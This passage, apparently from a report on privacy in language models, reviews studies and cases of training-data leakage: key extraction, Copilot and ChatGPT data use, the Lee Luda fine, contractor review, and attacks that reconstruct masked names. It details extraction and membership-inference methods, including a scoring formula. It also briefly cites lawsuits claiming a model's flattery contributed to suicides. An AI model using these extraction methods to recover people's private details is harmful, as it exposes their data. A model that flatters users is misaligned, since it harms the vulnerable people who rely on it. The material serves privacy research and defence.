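Zhao and colleagues showed in September 2026 that an attacker can extract keys using only a model's text output, without its probabilities. They fine-tuned three open models on code samples containing their own keys, 100 for each of five services. Asking the models directly recovered an average of 28 to 44 keys per service. When the researchers trained a second model on the first one's answers and searched that model instead, the average rose to 35 to 49. Because there were so few training samples, these rates are a better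 guide to the risk when a company fine-tunes a model on its own code than when a model is trained on all of GitHub.

The researchers also obtained six keys from models already in use: one from OpenAI's GPT-Codex 5.3, two from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and three from Qwen3-27B, an open Chinese model. All six appear in public code on GitHub. The researchers did not test whether the keys worked, so some may be cancelled or harmless. Six selected examples do not show how often models leak keys, but they are evidence that recent commercial models still reproduce keys from public code.

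### Training on users' own code

Researchers can confirm a leak by searching GitHub only if the original code is public, which limits what outsiders can learn about tools that also train on private code. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has used individual customers' interactions with Copilot to train its models unless they opt out. This applies to the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans and covers prompts, suggestions that users accept or change, code around the cursor, comments and file names. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. heise online's *Only with opt-out* adds that students and teachers with a free Pro plan are also exempt.

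GitHub says it does not train on private repositories "at rest". But Copilot processes private code while someone is working on it, and that code can enter training unless the user has opted out. A password near the cursor could therefore end up in a model that serves other people. GitHub's announcement does not mention masking passwords or keys before training. It says GitHub wants the data because users accepted more suggestions after it trained on interactions from Microsoft employees. GitHub may share the data with Microsoft and its other affiliates, but not with outside model providers.

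Some organisations have set their own rules. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using personal Copilot plans on the university's code unless they have switched off training and obtained written approval. Programmers can also keep keys out of their code. Huang and colleagues recommend a credential manager, which stores keys separately and supplies them when the program runs.

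Niu and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model that leaks details from public code will probably also leak them from private code. If Copilot suggested a key from someone's private file, a search of GitHub would not find it, so researchers using the tests in this section would count the key as unconfirmed or discard it. GitHub could check for such leaks by planting canaries in the interaction data or by comparing Copilot's suggestions with the private code it trained on.

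## From 2021: chatbots trained on private conversations

People tell chatbots things that seldom appear in code files. When Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, nearly half said they had discussed health with it, and more than a third said they had discussed personal finances. Eighty-two per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher rating than they gave email or social media posts.

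Developers want such text because it shows what people ask for and where the answers go wrong. An early legal case over its use, in South Korea, involved a chatbot built from messages people had sent each other.

### Lee Luda

Lee Luda, also written Iruda, was a chatbot on Facebook Messenger that played a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. In early January 2021, users complained about its racist, homophobic and ableist replies. The press coverage led South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, to investigate how the Seoul start-up Scatter Lab had built the chatbot.

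Users of two Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love, had submitted the messages from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, which summarises the regulator's decision, Scatter Lab trained Lee Luda on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users. The regulator found that the company had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, mobile numbers or addresses.

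The chatbot Lee Luda selected each reply from a database of 100 million messages that Scatter Lab had collected from women in their twenties. Smart Reply also chose from stored sentences, but Google kept only the most frequent ones and had people check the groups of sentences. Unless someone filters them out, a database as large as Scatter Lab's is bound to include many messages that only one person ever wrote. A private sentence could therefore reach a stranger word for word even if the model had memorised nothing.

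If Scatter Lab had masked every name and number in the database, the chatbot could not have sent a stranger someone's phone number from it. But it could still have replied with a sentence such as "I start chemotherapy in Leeds on Monday."

The company had also posted AI models on GitHub between October 2019 and January 2021, together with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 place names without the district or neighbourhood, and they revealed people's gender and relationships. The regulator applied a rule that forbids companies sharing pseudonymised data from including anything that could identify a particular person. Someone who knows a couple may be able to identify them from their first names and town.

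Scatter Lab argued that its users had consented. The two apps' login terms mentioned "New Service Development", but the regulator decided that users could not have foreseen a public chatbot from those words. The Korea Times (2021) reported that the company had notified users without giving them a choice, and had not asked the other person in each conversation. Scatter Lab was also accused of collecting data from more than 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent.

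On 28 April 2021 the regulator penalised Scatter Lab for eight violations. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) reports a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won fine, totalling 103.3 million won (about $92,900). That is about 15 US cents for each of the 600,000 users. Some users also sued, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists a Seoul court's 12 June 2025 judgment, which is under appeal.

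Scatter Lab had not tried to remove personal details from the training text, so no detector failed there. The company failed first in obtaining consent and then in designing the chatbot. People who submitted messages to one app had not agreed to have them used as replies in another product, and better masking would not have changed that.

### What OpenAI does with ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI gives its users more notice and more control than Scatter Lab did, though it still trains on many of their chats unless they object. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default in the Free, Plus and Pro plans. The rules in November 2026 were as follows:

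| Kind of conversation | May OpenAI train on it? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat on a Free, Plus or Pro plan | Yes, unless the user has opted out |
| Temporary chat | No, as long as the user does not save it |
| Chat that the user rates with a thumbs up or down | Yes, the whole conversation, even after opting out |
| "Daybreak" session, for more sensitive work such as cybersecurity | Yes, even after opting out |
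| Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, and the developer platform | Not by default |

The exception for ratings is easy to trigger by accident. If someone who has opted out discusses a diagnosis over 30 messages and then clicks "thumbs up" on one answer, the entire conversation becomes available for training.

Opting out applies only to new conversations. Users can delete old ones, and OpenAI says it then removes them from its systems within 30 days, unless it has to keep them for security or legal reasons or has already "de-identified and disassociated" them from the account. The last exception makes accurate masking more important, because if the software missed a surname, OpenAI could keep it after the user deleted the chat. Deleting a chat also doesn't change a model that has already trained on it.

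OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, but it does not name a detector or give a recall figure there. OpenAI's published tests of Privacy Filter do not show how many personal details it would miss in real ChatGPT conversations.

In a document from August 2025, OpenAI (2025) advertised an earlier Privacy Filter's "state-of-the-art precision". Precision is less useful than recall to a user who worries about leaks, because a filter that masks one of 100 names and nothing else has perfect precision but a recall of 1 per cent.

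Even a filter with high recall leaves sensitive details in many conversations. If it catches 98 per cent of sensitive fields and its misses are independent, a long conversation with 20 such fields has a one in three chance of keeping at least one. In practice, misses tend to cluster around the same unusual names, so the missed details would be concentrated in fewer conversations.

### The contractors who read the chats

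In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and rate ChatGPT's answers. He had seen leaked internal documents and real prompts, some of which contained sensitive personal information. OpenAI told him that it tries to remove personal information before reviewers see a prompt, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through.

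The reviewers do not see usernames, but *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they can see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which sometimes indicates what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. Such a summary can undo some of the masking. Suppose the vet from Marlowby asks how to tell a client about a mistake in surgery. Her question names nobody, so a filter would have little to remove. But if the summary mentions a rural veterinary practice and the region, a reviewer from the area might work out who she is.

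The leaked prompts are evidence that the filter misses some details, but they are only a selection, so they can't be used to estimate what share it misses. They also reveal little about memorisation. A contractor who reads a chat learns its contents whether or not a model trains on it, but has a duty of confidentiality. A model that has memorised a line may repeat it to anyone, even if nobody at OpenAI has read it. The filter is the only link between the two risks. If OpenAI uses similar software to prepare its training data, some of the details that reached reviewers will have reached the training text too.

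Checking a filter also requires people to read what it has processed. In April 2026, OpenAI recommended human review of Privacy Filter's results in sensitive cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open source model that strips personal data from text*. To measure how many names its filter leaves in real chats, a company needs a person or a better detector to check a sample of those chats.

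Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses reviewers. According to Constantin, Anthropic limits this to users who have switched the setting on and removes account identifiers first, while Google tells users of its Gemini chatbot that people review some saved chats. Removing account identifiers hides who owns the account, but a name that the user typed into the conversation remains unless another step removes it.

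Much of the dispute is about whether users knew that people might read their chats. One person who works with the prompts told Cox they did not think users knew. Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users this. OpenAI did not answer before publication, but later pointed to a help page. By December 2026, OpenAI listed four reasons for staff or outside providers to read user content: investigating abuse or security incidents, giving support, handling legal matters, and improving models, the last only if the user has not opted out. On the same page, OpenAI asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed or used.

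Two days after Cox's report, two users filed a proposed class action. They claim that OpenAI misled people about how private their conversations were, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Another proposed class action followed in October. Its plaintiffs allege that the company trained models on sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. Both cases are at an early stage, and their claims are still allegations.

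In Europe, masking data may not remove a company's duty to tell users who will see it. Constantin points to *EDPS v SRB*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that a company must inform people when it collects their data, before it passes the data on. This duty applies whether or not the recipient could identify anyone, because the court judged it from the collecting organisation's point of view. On Constantin's reading, OpenAI had to tell European users about reviewers even if its filter worked perfectly. The case was not about chatbots, so a court would still have to apply the rule to one.

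### Chats that reached other users

ChatGPT conversations have reached strangers in other ways, some of which look like memorisation at first. In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug showed users the titles of other people's chats. The Decoder reports that a user named Whiteside later found conversations in his chat history that he said had not been there before. OpenAI said it was investigating.

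In both cases the unfamiliar text appeared in the list of saved chats. A model that had memorised a conversation would reproduce parts of it in an answer rather than add an entry to someone's history. Misdirected records are a more likely explanation, as they were for SwiftKey in 2016.

Links for sharing chats caused a larger exposure. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reports that a researcher found more than 130,000 chatbot conversations on the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages. Users had made these chats shareable, possibly without realising that anyone could then find them. If a developer later collects those pages as web text, private chats can also enter training this way, including those with a competitor's product and those from users who had opted out.

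None of these incidents shows a chatbot repeating one user's conversation to another because it had been trained on that conversation. Such a leak is possible, since researchers have extracted web text from ChatGPT, but an outsider would struggle to prove that one had happened, because private chats, like private code, cannot be found with a web search. A user who received a stranger's sentence would probably assume the chatbot had made it up, and the stranger would not see the output.

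### Whether a trained model contains personal data

Data protection law usually applies to personal data, so how it treats a trained model depends on whether the model contains any. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation includes storage in its definition of "processing". If the parameters count as personal data, a company therefore needs a legal basis even to keep the model, and a person may be able to demand that it erase their details from it. If they don't, the law still covers the collection of training text and the model's answers, but the company can keep and distribute the model more freely.

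Stout (2026) argues in *LLMs Are Not Databases* that models should not be treated as stores of personal data. His paper, written for the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research organisation, deals mainly with US federal law and California's privacy act. He argues that a database holds records someone can look up, whereas a model's parameters hold probabilities for sequences of tokens. Because US law generally attaches liability to disclosure, use or access, he concludes that a model should raise a privacy problem of its own only when its output discloses something about an identifiable person. He leaves aside whether the training was lawful.

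He also distinguishes disclosure from invention. If a model writes that John Doe is a lawyer in Chicago, it may have combined a common name, a common profession and a large city. The statement can be false and harmful, but it is not evidence that the model retained anything about a real John Doe. The experiments by Luo and colleagues support this distinction, because most of the correct email addresses they obtained were easy to guess.

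For the rest of his case, he uses extraction tests to show that memorisation is rare. Recent large models reproduced the original continuation in about 1 to 4 per cent of test cases, and 0.03 to 1.4 per cent of the output of several open models contained recoverable training text. He also cites the GPT-2 experiment, which he describes as 604 extractions from more than 600,000 outputs, "about a 0.1% rate".

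That last figure is a minimum, because Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues checked only a small part of the output. A court that read "at least 0.1 per cent" as "only 0.1 per cent" could badly underestimate how much the model copies.

Stout also wrongly counts phone numbers among the predictable strings that models memorise most easily. The words before a phone number are often predictable, but most of its digits are not. The canary tests showed that a model can memorise even random digits if it trains on them often enough, so it can memorise a phone number that appears nowhere on the web.

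Stout writes that models are unlikely to reproduce details about private individuals unless the web repeats them many times. The evidence largely supports this for models trained mainly on web text. But the Enron experiment by Wang and Asokan showed that the risk is different when a company fine-tunes a model on its customers' conversations. Results from either kind of model are poor evidence about the other.

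A low average leak rate can still leave many people exposed. If a model was trained on a million people's phone numbers and an attacker can extract 0.1 per cent of them, the company can truthfully say that leaks are rare, but a thousand people's numbers are still available, and each of those people has a complaint. The measured rate can also depend on the test. Nakka and colleagues extracted several times as many email addresses with repeated queries as with a single one, so lawyers for a company and for a claimant would prefer to cite different tests.

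The fairer test depends on what a real attacker could do. A public chatbot may limit the number of questions and block requests for phone numbers, but those limits don't apply to someone who has downloaded the model's parameters. A standard based on the deployed service's output is therefore too lenient if the developer releases the parameters publicly.

A claimant would also have to show that a correct answer came from the training data rather than a guess. The most convincing evidence would be a comparison with a similar model that was not trained on the claimant's chats, as in the Hubble experiment. Few claimants could make this comparison, because the provider holds both the chats and the earlier versions of the model.

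In its decision, the Korean regulator did not have to decide whether parameters alone can be personal data, because it objected to messages that people could read on GitHub and to a chatbot that gave out stored messages.

### Brown and colleagues on context

Brown and colleagues argue that no software can reliably decide what in a conversation is personal. This objection comes before the legal question of whether a model outputs anything personal. They rely on the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity", which holds that whether sharing information is acceptable depends on whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. A change in any one of these can turn an acceptable disclosure into a violation.

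In her email, Maria Keller tells Tom about her chemotherapy so that he will understand a slow reply. If Tom passes the same sentence to her employer, the words stay the same but the recipient and the terms of sharing change. Masking changes only the words, and a detector cannot determine from her sentence who will receive it next.

Some of the context needed to judge whether a message is private lies outside the text. When Alice tells Bob about her divorce and he asks about custody of her children, his message reveals the divorce to anyone who understands why people discuss custody. A detector would have to make the same inference. Brown and colleagues add that even a human reader may lack the background to judge a message, and that masking one passage can change how sensitive the remaining text is. Sensitivity also changes over time, and a training set masked once cannot reflect those changes.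 The findings of the Panama Papers were secret during the investigation and public afterwards, while the identities of the journalists' sources have to stay secret indefinitely.

The hardest case for masking that Brown and colleagues discuss is a crisis line. Someone who texts a counsellor during a mental health crisis expects the counsellor to tell no one, except perhaps the emergency services if there is danger. Brown and colleagues argue that passing on any of the conversation is therefore a violation, however well it is masked. They note that Crisis Text Line, a prominent American helpline, admitted to sharing such data to help a for-profit company train language models for customer service.

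Because differential privacy cannot fully protect secrets that several people share, Brown and colleagues think the only way to guarantee privacy is to train on text that its writers intended for the public. Text that anyone can read online may not qualify, since the web contains leaked emails, personal details posted out of malice, and posts meant for friends.

### The reply from usefulness and consent

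This conclusion applies only if the goal is to guarantee privacy. Brown and colleagues concede that, for an individual user, a model trained with masking or differential privacy is better than the same model trained without either. A developer can accept that no method covers every secret and still argue that the remaining risk is small enough to accept, as people do when they send a confidential email.

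In return, users get a more useful model. OpenAI says that training on conversations makes its models more accurate and safer. In Project Lily, for example, reviewers were teaching ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop describing itself as if it were human. Several lawsuits claim that an earlier model's flattery contributed to suicides. Real conversations are a good place to find flattery, since it may develop over weeks of personal talk that no tester would think to invent. But this is a better argument for reviewing selected chats than for training on everyone's, since a company could look for such faults in the chats of volunteers.

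Brown and colleagues doubt that consent can resolve the privacy problem. They argue that even specialists only partly understand what a model may reveal, so a user who ticks a box cannot know what they are agreeing to. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, some people called their chats highly sensitive but still discussed their health in them. They may not have thought about training, which would fit this concern, or they may have decided that the help was worth the risk.

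Leaving training off until the user turns it on would separate those two groups better than leaving it on by default, because a person who never opens the settings has not decided anything. Clearer notice would also help, but neither change helps the people users write about. When someone asks a chatbot how to support a friend with cancer, the friend has no account and no setting to change. Masking can remove the friend's name, but someone who knows both people may still recognise the story.

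Brown and colleagues suggest a compromise that avoids much of this difficulty. A developer would train the shared model on public text, then adapt a separate copy to each user's own messages, on that user's device and for that user alone. Information about the friend's illness would then stay with someone who already knows about it. But the shared model would not be trained on the conversation, so its developer would lose the data that OpenAI says it needs to improve ChatGPT for everyone.

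## From 2023: attacks on models trained on masked text

In 2023, Lukas and colleagues tested whether masking names and numbers in training text keeps them out of a model's output. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on three collections of text, with and without masking, and then attacked the models. Even if masking keeps these details out, it cannot settle who should see a private message.

The first collection was 118,161 short passages from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The second was a sample of more than 120,000 Enron emails. The third was 78,794 public reviews of doctors, dentists and other health services, some of which described a relative's illness with dates and places.

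### Three attacks as games

Lukas and colleagues turned three of the attacks from the first section into games with fixed rules, so that they could measure leaks exactly. In each game, a challenger draws training texts at random and trains a model on them. The attacker can give the model any text and see the probability of every possible next token.

In the extraction game, C is the set of different sensitive fields in the training text. The attacker knows only how many there are, and submits a list C̃ that is no longer than C. The score is the expected share of C on the list:

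extraction recall = |C ∩ C̃| / |C|

In the reconstruction game, the challenger picks a training sentence, masks its sensitive fields and asks the attacker to guess one of them. The score is the probability that the attacker's single guess is right. The inference game also gives the attacker a list of candidates that includes the right answer.

For the extraction attack, the researchers had each model write 15,000 passages from an empty prompt, about 4 million tokens in all, and collected the names. They discarded any name that also appeared in 13 million tokens generated by the original GPT-2, because the model might not have learned it from fine-tuning.

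Earlier reconstruction attacks used only the words before the gap. Lukas and colleagues also used the words after it, although GPT-2 reads only from left to right. A public gap-filling model first filled any other gaps in the sentence. GPT-2 then suggested 64 candidates for the missing name. The attacker put each one into the sentence and kept the one that gave the whole sentence the lowest perplexity. The table shows how often this worked on GPT-2-Large, which has 774 million parameters, after training on unmasked text:

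| Training text | Reconstruction, words before the gap only | Reconstruction, whole sentence | Inference from 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 5.8% | 18.3% | 70.1% |
| Enron emails | 1.8% | 12.7% | 50.5% |
| Health reviews | 0.7% | 1.7% | 28.3% |

On the emails, the attack chose the right name about 70 per cent of the time when that name was among GPT-2's 64 suggestions. Most failures therefore happened because the name was not among the suggestions. Inference succeeds much more often because the attacker already has a list that includes the name, such as a clinic's patient list or a company's staff directory.

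### The same model with and without masking

For the court cases, Lukas and colleagues compared GPT-2-Large under four kinds of training:

| Measure | No defence | Differential privacy (ε = 8) | Masking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction recall | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Reconstruction | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Inference from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Membership inference (AUC) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
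| Perplexity | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

Random guessing among 100 candidates succeeds 1 per cent of the time, so the masked model gave the attacker no measurable help with names. With differential privacy, which limits each passage's influence on the model, the attacker still succeeded eight times as often as random guessing. Differential privacy protects individual passages, but the average name in the court cases appeared almost five times. Names that appeared only once sometimes leaked from the unprotected models but never from the differentially private ones.

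These defences raise perplexity. For masking, the increase is more fairly measured from the 14 given in an earlier section than from 9. Differential privacy does not remove the names, so its increase from 9 to 14 is a real loss of accuracy. Adding differential privacy to masking left the rounded perplexity at 16.

Differential privacy mainly fails on repeated details, so Lukas and colleagues suggest that developers who train with it could mask mainly the frequently repeated details and rely on the noise to protect the rare ones. This would mask less text, but they did not test it, and it would require a detector that also counts how often each detail occurs.

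### Names that the test could not count

The zeros in the masking column do not prove that masking works perfectly, because Lukas and colleagues used the same software to mask the training text and to list the names that an attacker got credit for finding. Any name the software did not recognise stayed in the training text but was missing from that list.

An earlier section described a customer who called her husband Bear. If the detector classifies "Bear" as an ordinary word, the nickname stays in the training text and the model may learn it. If the model later writes "my husband Bear", the same detector misses the name again, and the test records no leak.

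If the detector missed one name in ten, and the model revealed those names at the same 23 per cent rate as the unprotected model, about 2.3 per cent of all names would leak. That is close to the 3 per cent that leaked under differential privacy. The real figure could be higher or lower, since the missed names may be more unusual or less often repeated than the rest.

The test could still catch one kind of miss, a name that the detector found in some passages but overlooked in others. Such a name was on the list, and the model could have learned it from the passages where it remained. The scores of zero suggest that these names seldom leaked.

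Lukas and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe their results as a lower bound on leakage. One remedy is to use text in which people have marked the sensitive passages by hand. The researchers considered one such collection, the Text Anonymization Benchmark, but its 1,268 court cases were too few to train a useful model with differential privacy. A developer could instead add made-up names that the detector is known to miss to the training text, then check whether the trained model reveals them.

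### What the model still remembers after masking

The membership inference scores apply to the text that masking leaves in place. AUC is the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen training passage higher than a randomly chosen passage from outside the training set, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers trained their own models on similar text and looked for passages that the attacked model predicted unusually well compared with their own models.

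Masking lowered the attack's AUC only from 0.96 to 0.82. The model was trained without the names, but it still predicted the rest of its training passages better than similar new ones. In Maria Keller's masked email, the rest would include the sentence about starting chemotherapy in Leeds.

Membership inference can detect much weaker traces than extraction needs, so an AUC of 0.82 does not mean that the model will recite the passage. But Lukas and colleagues found that in models trained on unmasked text, missing names were easiest to reconstruct in the passages most exposed to membership inference. The same kind of memorisation can expose anything sensitive that remains in a masked passage.

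### Recollect and Rank

A 2025 attack called Recollect and Rank seems at first to contradict the zeros. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe it in *R.R* as recovering personal details from masked training data, and conclude that such data is not safe. The attack got its best results on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, where it filled 26 per cent of the gaps in court cases, 33 per cent in Enron emails and 29 per cent in artificial texts. The best earlier methods filled 14, 19 and 12 per cent.

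However, the attacked models had trained on the original, unmasked text. In the paper's formal description, a developer fine-tunes a model on a private collection, and an attacker obtains copies of the same texts with the details masked. The experiment therefore did not test masking before training, for which the comparable result is the 0 per cent that Lukas and colleagues measured.

It tests the danger that arises when a company trains on the original texts and masks only the copies it shares, as already seen in Wang and Asokan's Enron experiment.

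The "recollect" step gives the model the whole masked text and asks it to write the text out again with the gaps filled. Doing this 40 times for each missing detail produces a pool of candidates. The "rank" step scores each candidate M with the formula

score(M) = (L(M) − (Lᵣ(M) + b)) / (Lᵣ(M) + b)

Here L is the attacked model's average loss per token from the gap onwards, and Lᵣ is the loss of the public model the developer started from. A low loss means the model assigns the text a high probability. The constant b sets the weight of the comparison with the public model, and the attack picks the candidate with the lowest score.

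Suppose the missing word is a place. "London" has a loss of 1.0 in the attacked model and 1.2 in the public one, while "Marlowby" has losses of 1.1 and 2.0. London would rank first if only the attacked model's loss counted. With b = 2, the value used for Llama 3.1 8B, London scores −0.69 and Marlowby −0.73, so Marlowby ranks first. Fine-tuning made Marlowby much more likely, which suggests that the name came from the private text.

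This correction raised accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B by less than half a percentage point. Nearly all the improvement over earlier attacks came from better candidates and from using the words on both sides of the gap.

Meng and colleagues also counted every correct answer, including those the public model could have guessed, which Lukas and colleagues had excluded. Places were easier to recover than people's names, and Meng and colleagues point out that large cities such as New York are easy to guess. The attack may therefore have recovered some details without relying on anything the model learned from the private text.

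### Filling the gaps without having seen the text

Ochs and Habernal (2026), in *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques*, argue that published attacks make masking look weaker than it is. In many of these attacks, the missing details may have been in the attacking model's fine-tuning data or in the web text it was originally trained on. For example, GPT-3 identified 59 per cent of celebrities from masked biographies, but its training data included Wikipedia. They make the same criticism of the reconstruction attack by Lukas and colleagues, and it applies equally to Recollect and Rank.

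The criticism is sound if the question is how well masking by itself protects a document. It does not make those attacks unrealistic, because a company that trains a model on its original emails includes the details that masking would hide in the training data.

To see what a model can infer without such help, Ochs and Habernal looked for texts that it was unlikely to have seen. They chose 41 transcripts of little-watched travel videos, all uploaded after OpenAI had released the model they used, gpt-oss-120b. They also used 28 Czech court announcements from 2018. The courts take down the links to such documents within 30 days, and the researchers had come across the old addresses by chance. They translated the announcements into English, masked both sets with Presidio and gave the model three guesses for each gap:

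| | Travel videos | Czech court announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Masked details | 1,120 | 805 |
| Recovered exactly | 19.1% | 5.5% |
| Recovered in the most exposed document | 51.5% | 36.4% |
| Personal names recovered | 15.5% | 0.8% |

The model often succeeded because Presidio had left a clue elsewhere in the document. In one transcript, Presidio had masked "New York" but not "I Love NY gift shop", which let the model infer several of the masked places. The court announcements repeated one official's name three times, and Presidio missed it once, which revealed the other two.

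Counting missed fields one by one can understate how much information is exposed. If a detector finds nine mentions of a name and misses the tenth, its recall for that name is 90 per cent, but a reader of the whole document can use the tenth to fill in the other nine.

The figures also overstate the danger to private people. Most of the names recovered from the videos belonged to public or religious figures such as Buddha, and the model never recovered a video maker's name from the introduction. Where the text gave no clues, the model guessed common names. A man called Jan Novák could therefore count as exposed only because the model guesses that name first for any Czech man.

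Neither test involved training a model on the masked documents. The rates show what a knowledgeable reader could infer from a masked text. That text could be a passage that a completion model had memorised and repeated with its placeholders. Ochs and Habernal think that only truly private data would allow a fair test. Their university's ethics board refused to let them use leaked documents, partly because the people concerned had not consented. A company that already holds its customers' messages could run such a test internally.

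### Side effects on other people's details

The attacks above all target details in a fixed set of training text. In practice, developers add new text, improve their detectors and delete the data of people who object. *Privacy Ripple Effects* showed in 2025 that each of these changes can affect details the developer did not change.

The researchers inserted Enron email addresses into encyclopaedia text, each address exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL and other models on it. They saved the models at regular intervals and tested each version with 25,000 short prompts from the web. Some addresses leaked soon after the model had trained on them, while others became extractable only later, after it had trained on different text. In some settings, this delayed group made up as much as a third of the memorised addresses.

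Suppose a model trains on the address maria.keller@example.com and does not output it. Later it trains on text about other Marias and other Kellers. Those names can strengthen the sequence of tokens that forms her address, so that the model starts to output it even though the address was not in the later text.

To test this explanation, the researchers took 177 addresses that had become extractable late. They went back to the version of the model before each leak, removed the text that shared names with the address, and repeated the training. All but 10 of the addresses stayed hidden. Training on less text could by itself have changed the outcome. In a second experiment, the researchers swapped in fresh text without removing shared names, and the address still became extractable in about 36 per cent of trials. That experiment covered only four addresses, but the contrast with the first supports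 the explanation.

*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* also reports that adding personal details to the training data increased the extraction of other details by up to about 7.5 times. Removing some people's details could cause the retrained model to memorise other people's. Similarly, work from 2022 had found that deleting some training examples made membership inference more accurate on others. This became known as the onion effect, because removing the most exposed layer of examples uncovers another.

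A detector that masks 95 per cent of the addresses in a collection should greatly reduce the total number that leak, but these results suggest that the remaining 5 per cent may become less safe. An address that did not leak from last year's model could leak from this year's because a better detector removed its neighbours. None of these experiments replaced the details with placeholders, so the size of the effect under masking is unknown. Even so, a developer who changes the detector should repeat the leak test on the new model instead of relying on the old result.

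A company that fine-tunes a public model on its customers' messages may make the model reveal addresses from its original training data. Masking names in the messages should help prevent this, since shared names triggered the leaks. A leak test after fine-tuning should cover details from earlier training as well as the new messages.

### Fields that stay in the text but are not training targets

A developer can also leave a sensitive field in the text and skip it only in the loss calculation, so that training never directly rewards the model for predicting it. But the model still receives the field as input and uses it to predict the words that follow, so training can change how the model responds to that name or number. The remedy from the first section, which skips the loss on a filler token, is safer because the filler has already replaced the real value.

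In a common version of this, a company trains a model to turn one text into another. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which personal details appeared only in the input, never in the answer. In the largest medical test, models were trained on 26,306 German hospital reports to write the plan for follow-up care, which did not need the patient's name.

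The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name, plus the name's first letter, and let it continue with its most likely text. The table counts correct answers before and after fine-tuning, with the number of different names in brackets:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |
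| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |

The hospital reports were private, so before fine-tuning the models presumably got correct answers by guessing or by copying names from the preceding text. The smaller models gave more correct answers after fine-tuning, but in Llama 3.2 1B the number of different names stayed the same and the increase came entirely from repetition. The two largest models in the table gave fewer correct answers after fine-tuning. By this measure, the evidence that models memorise names from inputs alone is mixed.

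Other measurements point more clearly to a risk. After fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model assigned much higher probabilities to the names in the reports. On artificial financial texts, fine-tuning increased leaks of every kind of detail. Some of the increase in probability may come from learning which names are common in German hospital reports. A comparison with names from reports outside the training set would help to separate this effect from memorization.

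The number of times a name occurred explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. Lukas and colleagues had found that names appearing twice as often leaked twice as often, but they averaged over all names with the same count. Individual names can vary widely around such an average, so the two results are compatible. Szep and colleagues suspect that a name's usefulness for the task also matters. Names in page headers were frequent but irrelevant to the follow-up plan, and the model memorised them only when the researchers made the training steps about ten times larger.

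They also tried several defences that leave the names in place. With differential privacy, over 60 per cent fewer names from the reports appeared anywhere in the output, but training was unstable. Training the model after fine-tuning to withhold or forget names gave more consistent results. Penalising it for predicting names during fine-tuning worked less well. If the task does not need the names, masking them in the input is simpler than any of these defences, although the detector must also catch any copy in the answer.

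### Replacing all but the first copy

Since repetition causes much of the memorisation, another option is to mask only the repeats. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (Joshi and Smith, 2025) kept the first occurrence of each email address in a collection and replaced every later one with a made-up address. Each replacement kept one randomly chosen part of the original, so kay.mann@enron.com might become bob.mann@yahoo.org.

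They tested the method on 10,000 Enron emails with 24,480 different addresses, the most common of which appeared 879 times. For comparison, they also tried removing the email headers that contained repeated addresses. After training, they gave the models 16,000 ordinary prompts from the web and counted the real addresses in the output:

| Training text | Share of addresses extracted | Perplexity |
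|---|---|---|
| Original emails | 0.308% | 6.43 |
| Repeats replaced at random | 0.049% | 6.80 |
| Headers with repeats removed | 0.084% | 7.96 |

Joshi and Smith report that random replacement cut extraction by 80.8 per cent, but the averages in the table imply a cut of 84 per cent, from about 75 addresses to 12. The model lost little accuracy. Its perplexity rose by 5.7 per cent, compared with 24 per cent when headers were removed.

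It is harder to say when a developer should prefer this to masking every copy. The software has to find all the addresses to replace the repeats, but it leaves one real copy of each in the text, so someone whose address occurs only once gets no protection. The comparison also lacks a model trained with every address masked, so it does not show what the developer gains by keeping the first copies.

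The prompts were random web text, and an attacker who knows the words before an address would probably extract more addresses. The replacements may also create a risk, because an invented address can belong to a real person. They also fill the training text with names similar to the real ones, and similar names triggered late leaks in the experiments on ripple effects. If that happened here, removing repeats helped more than the similar names hurt, since the number of extracted real addresses still fell sharply.

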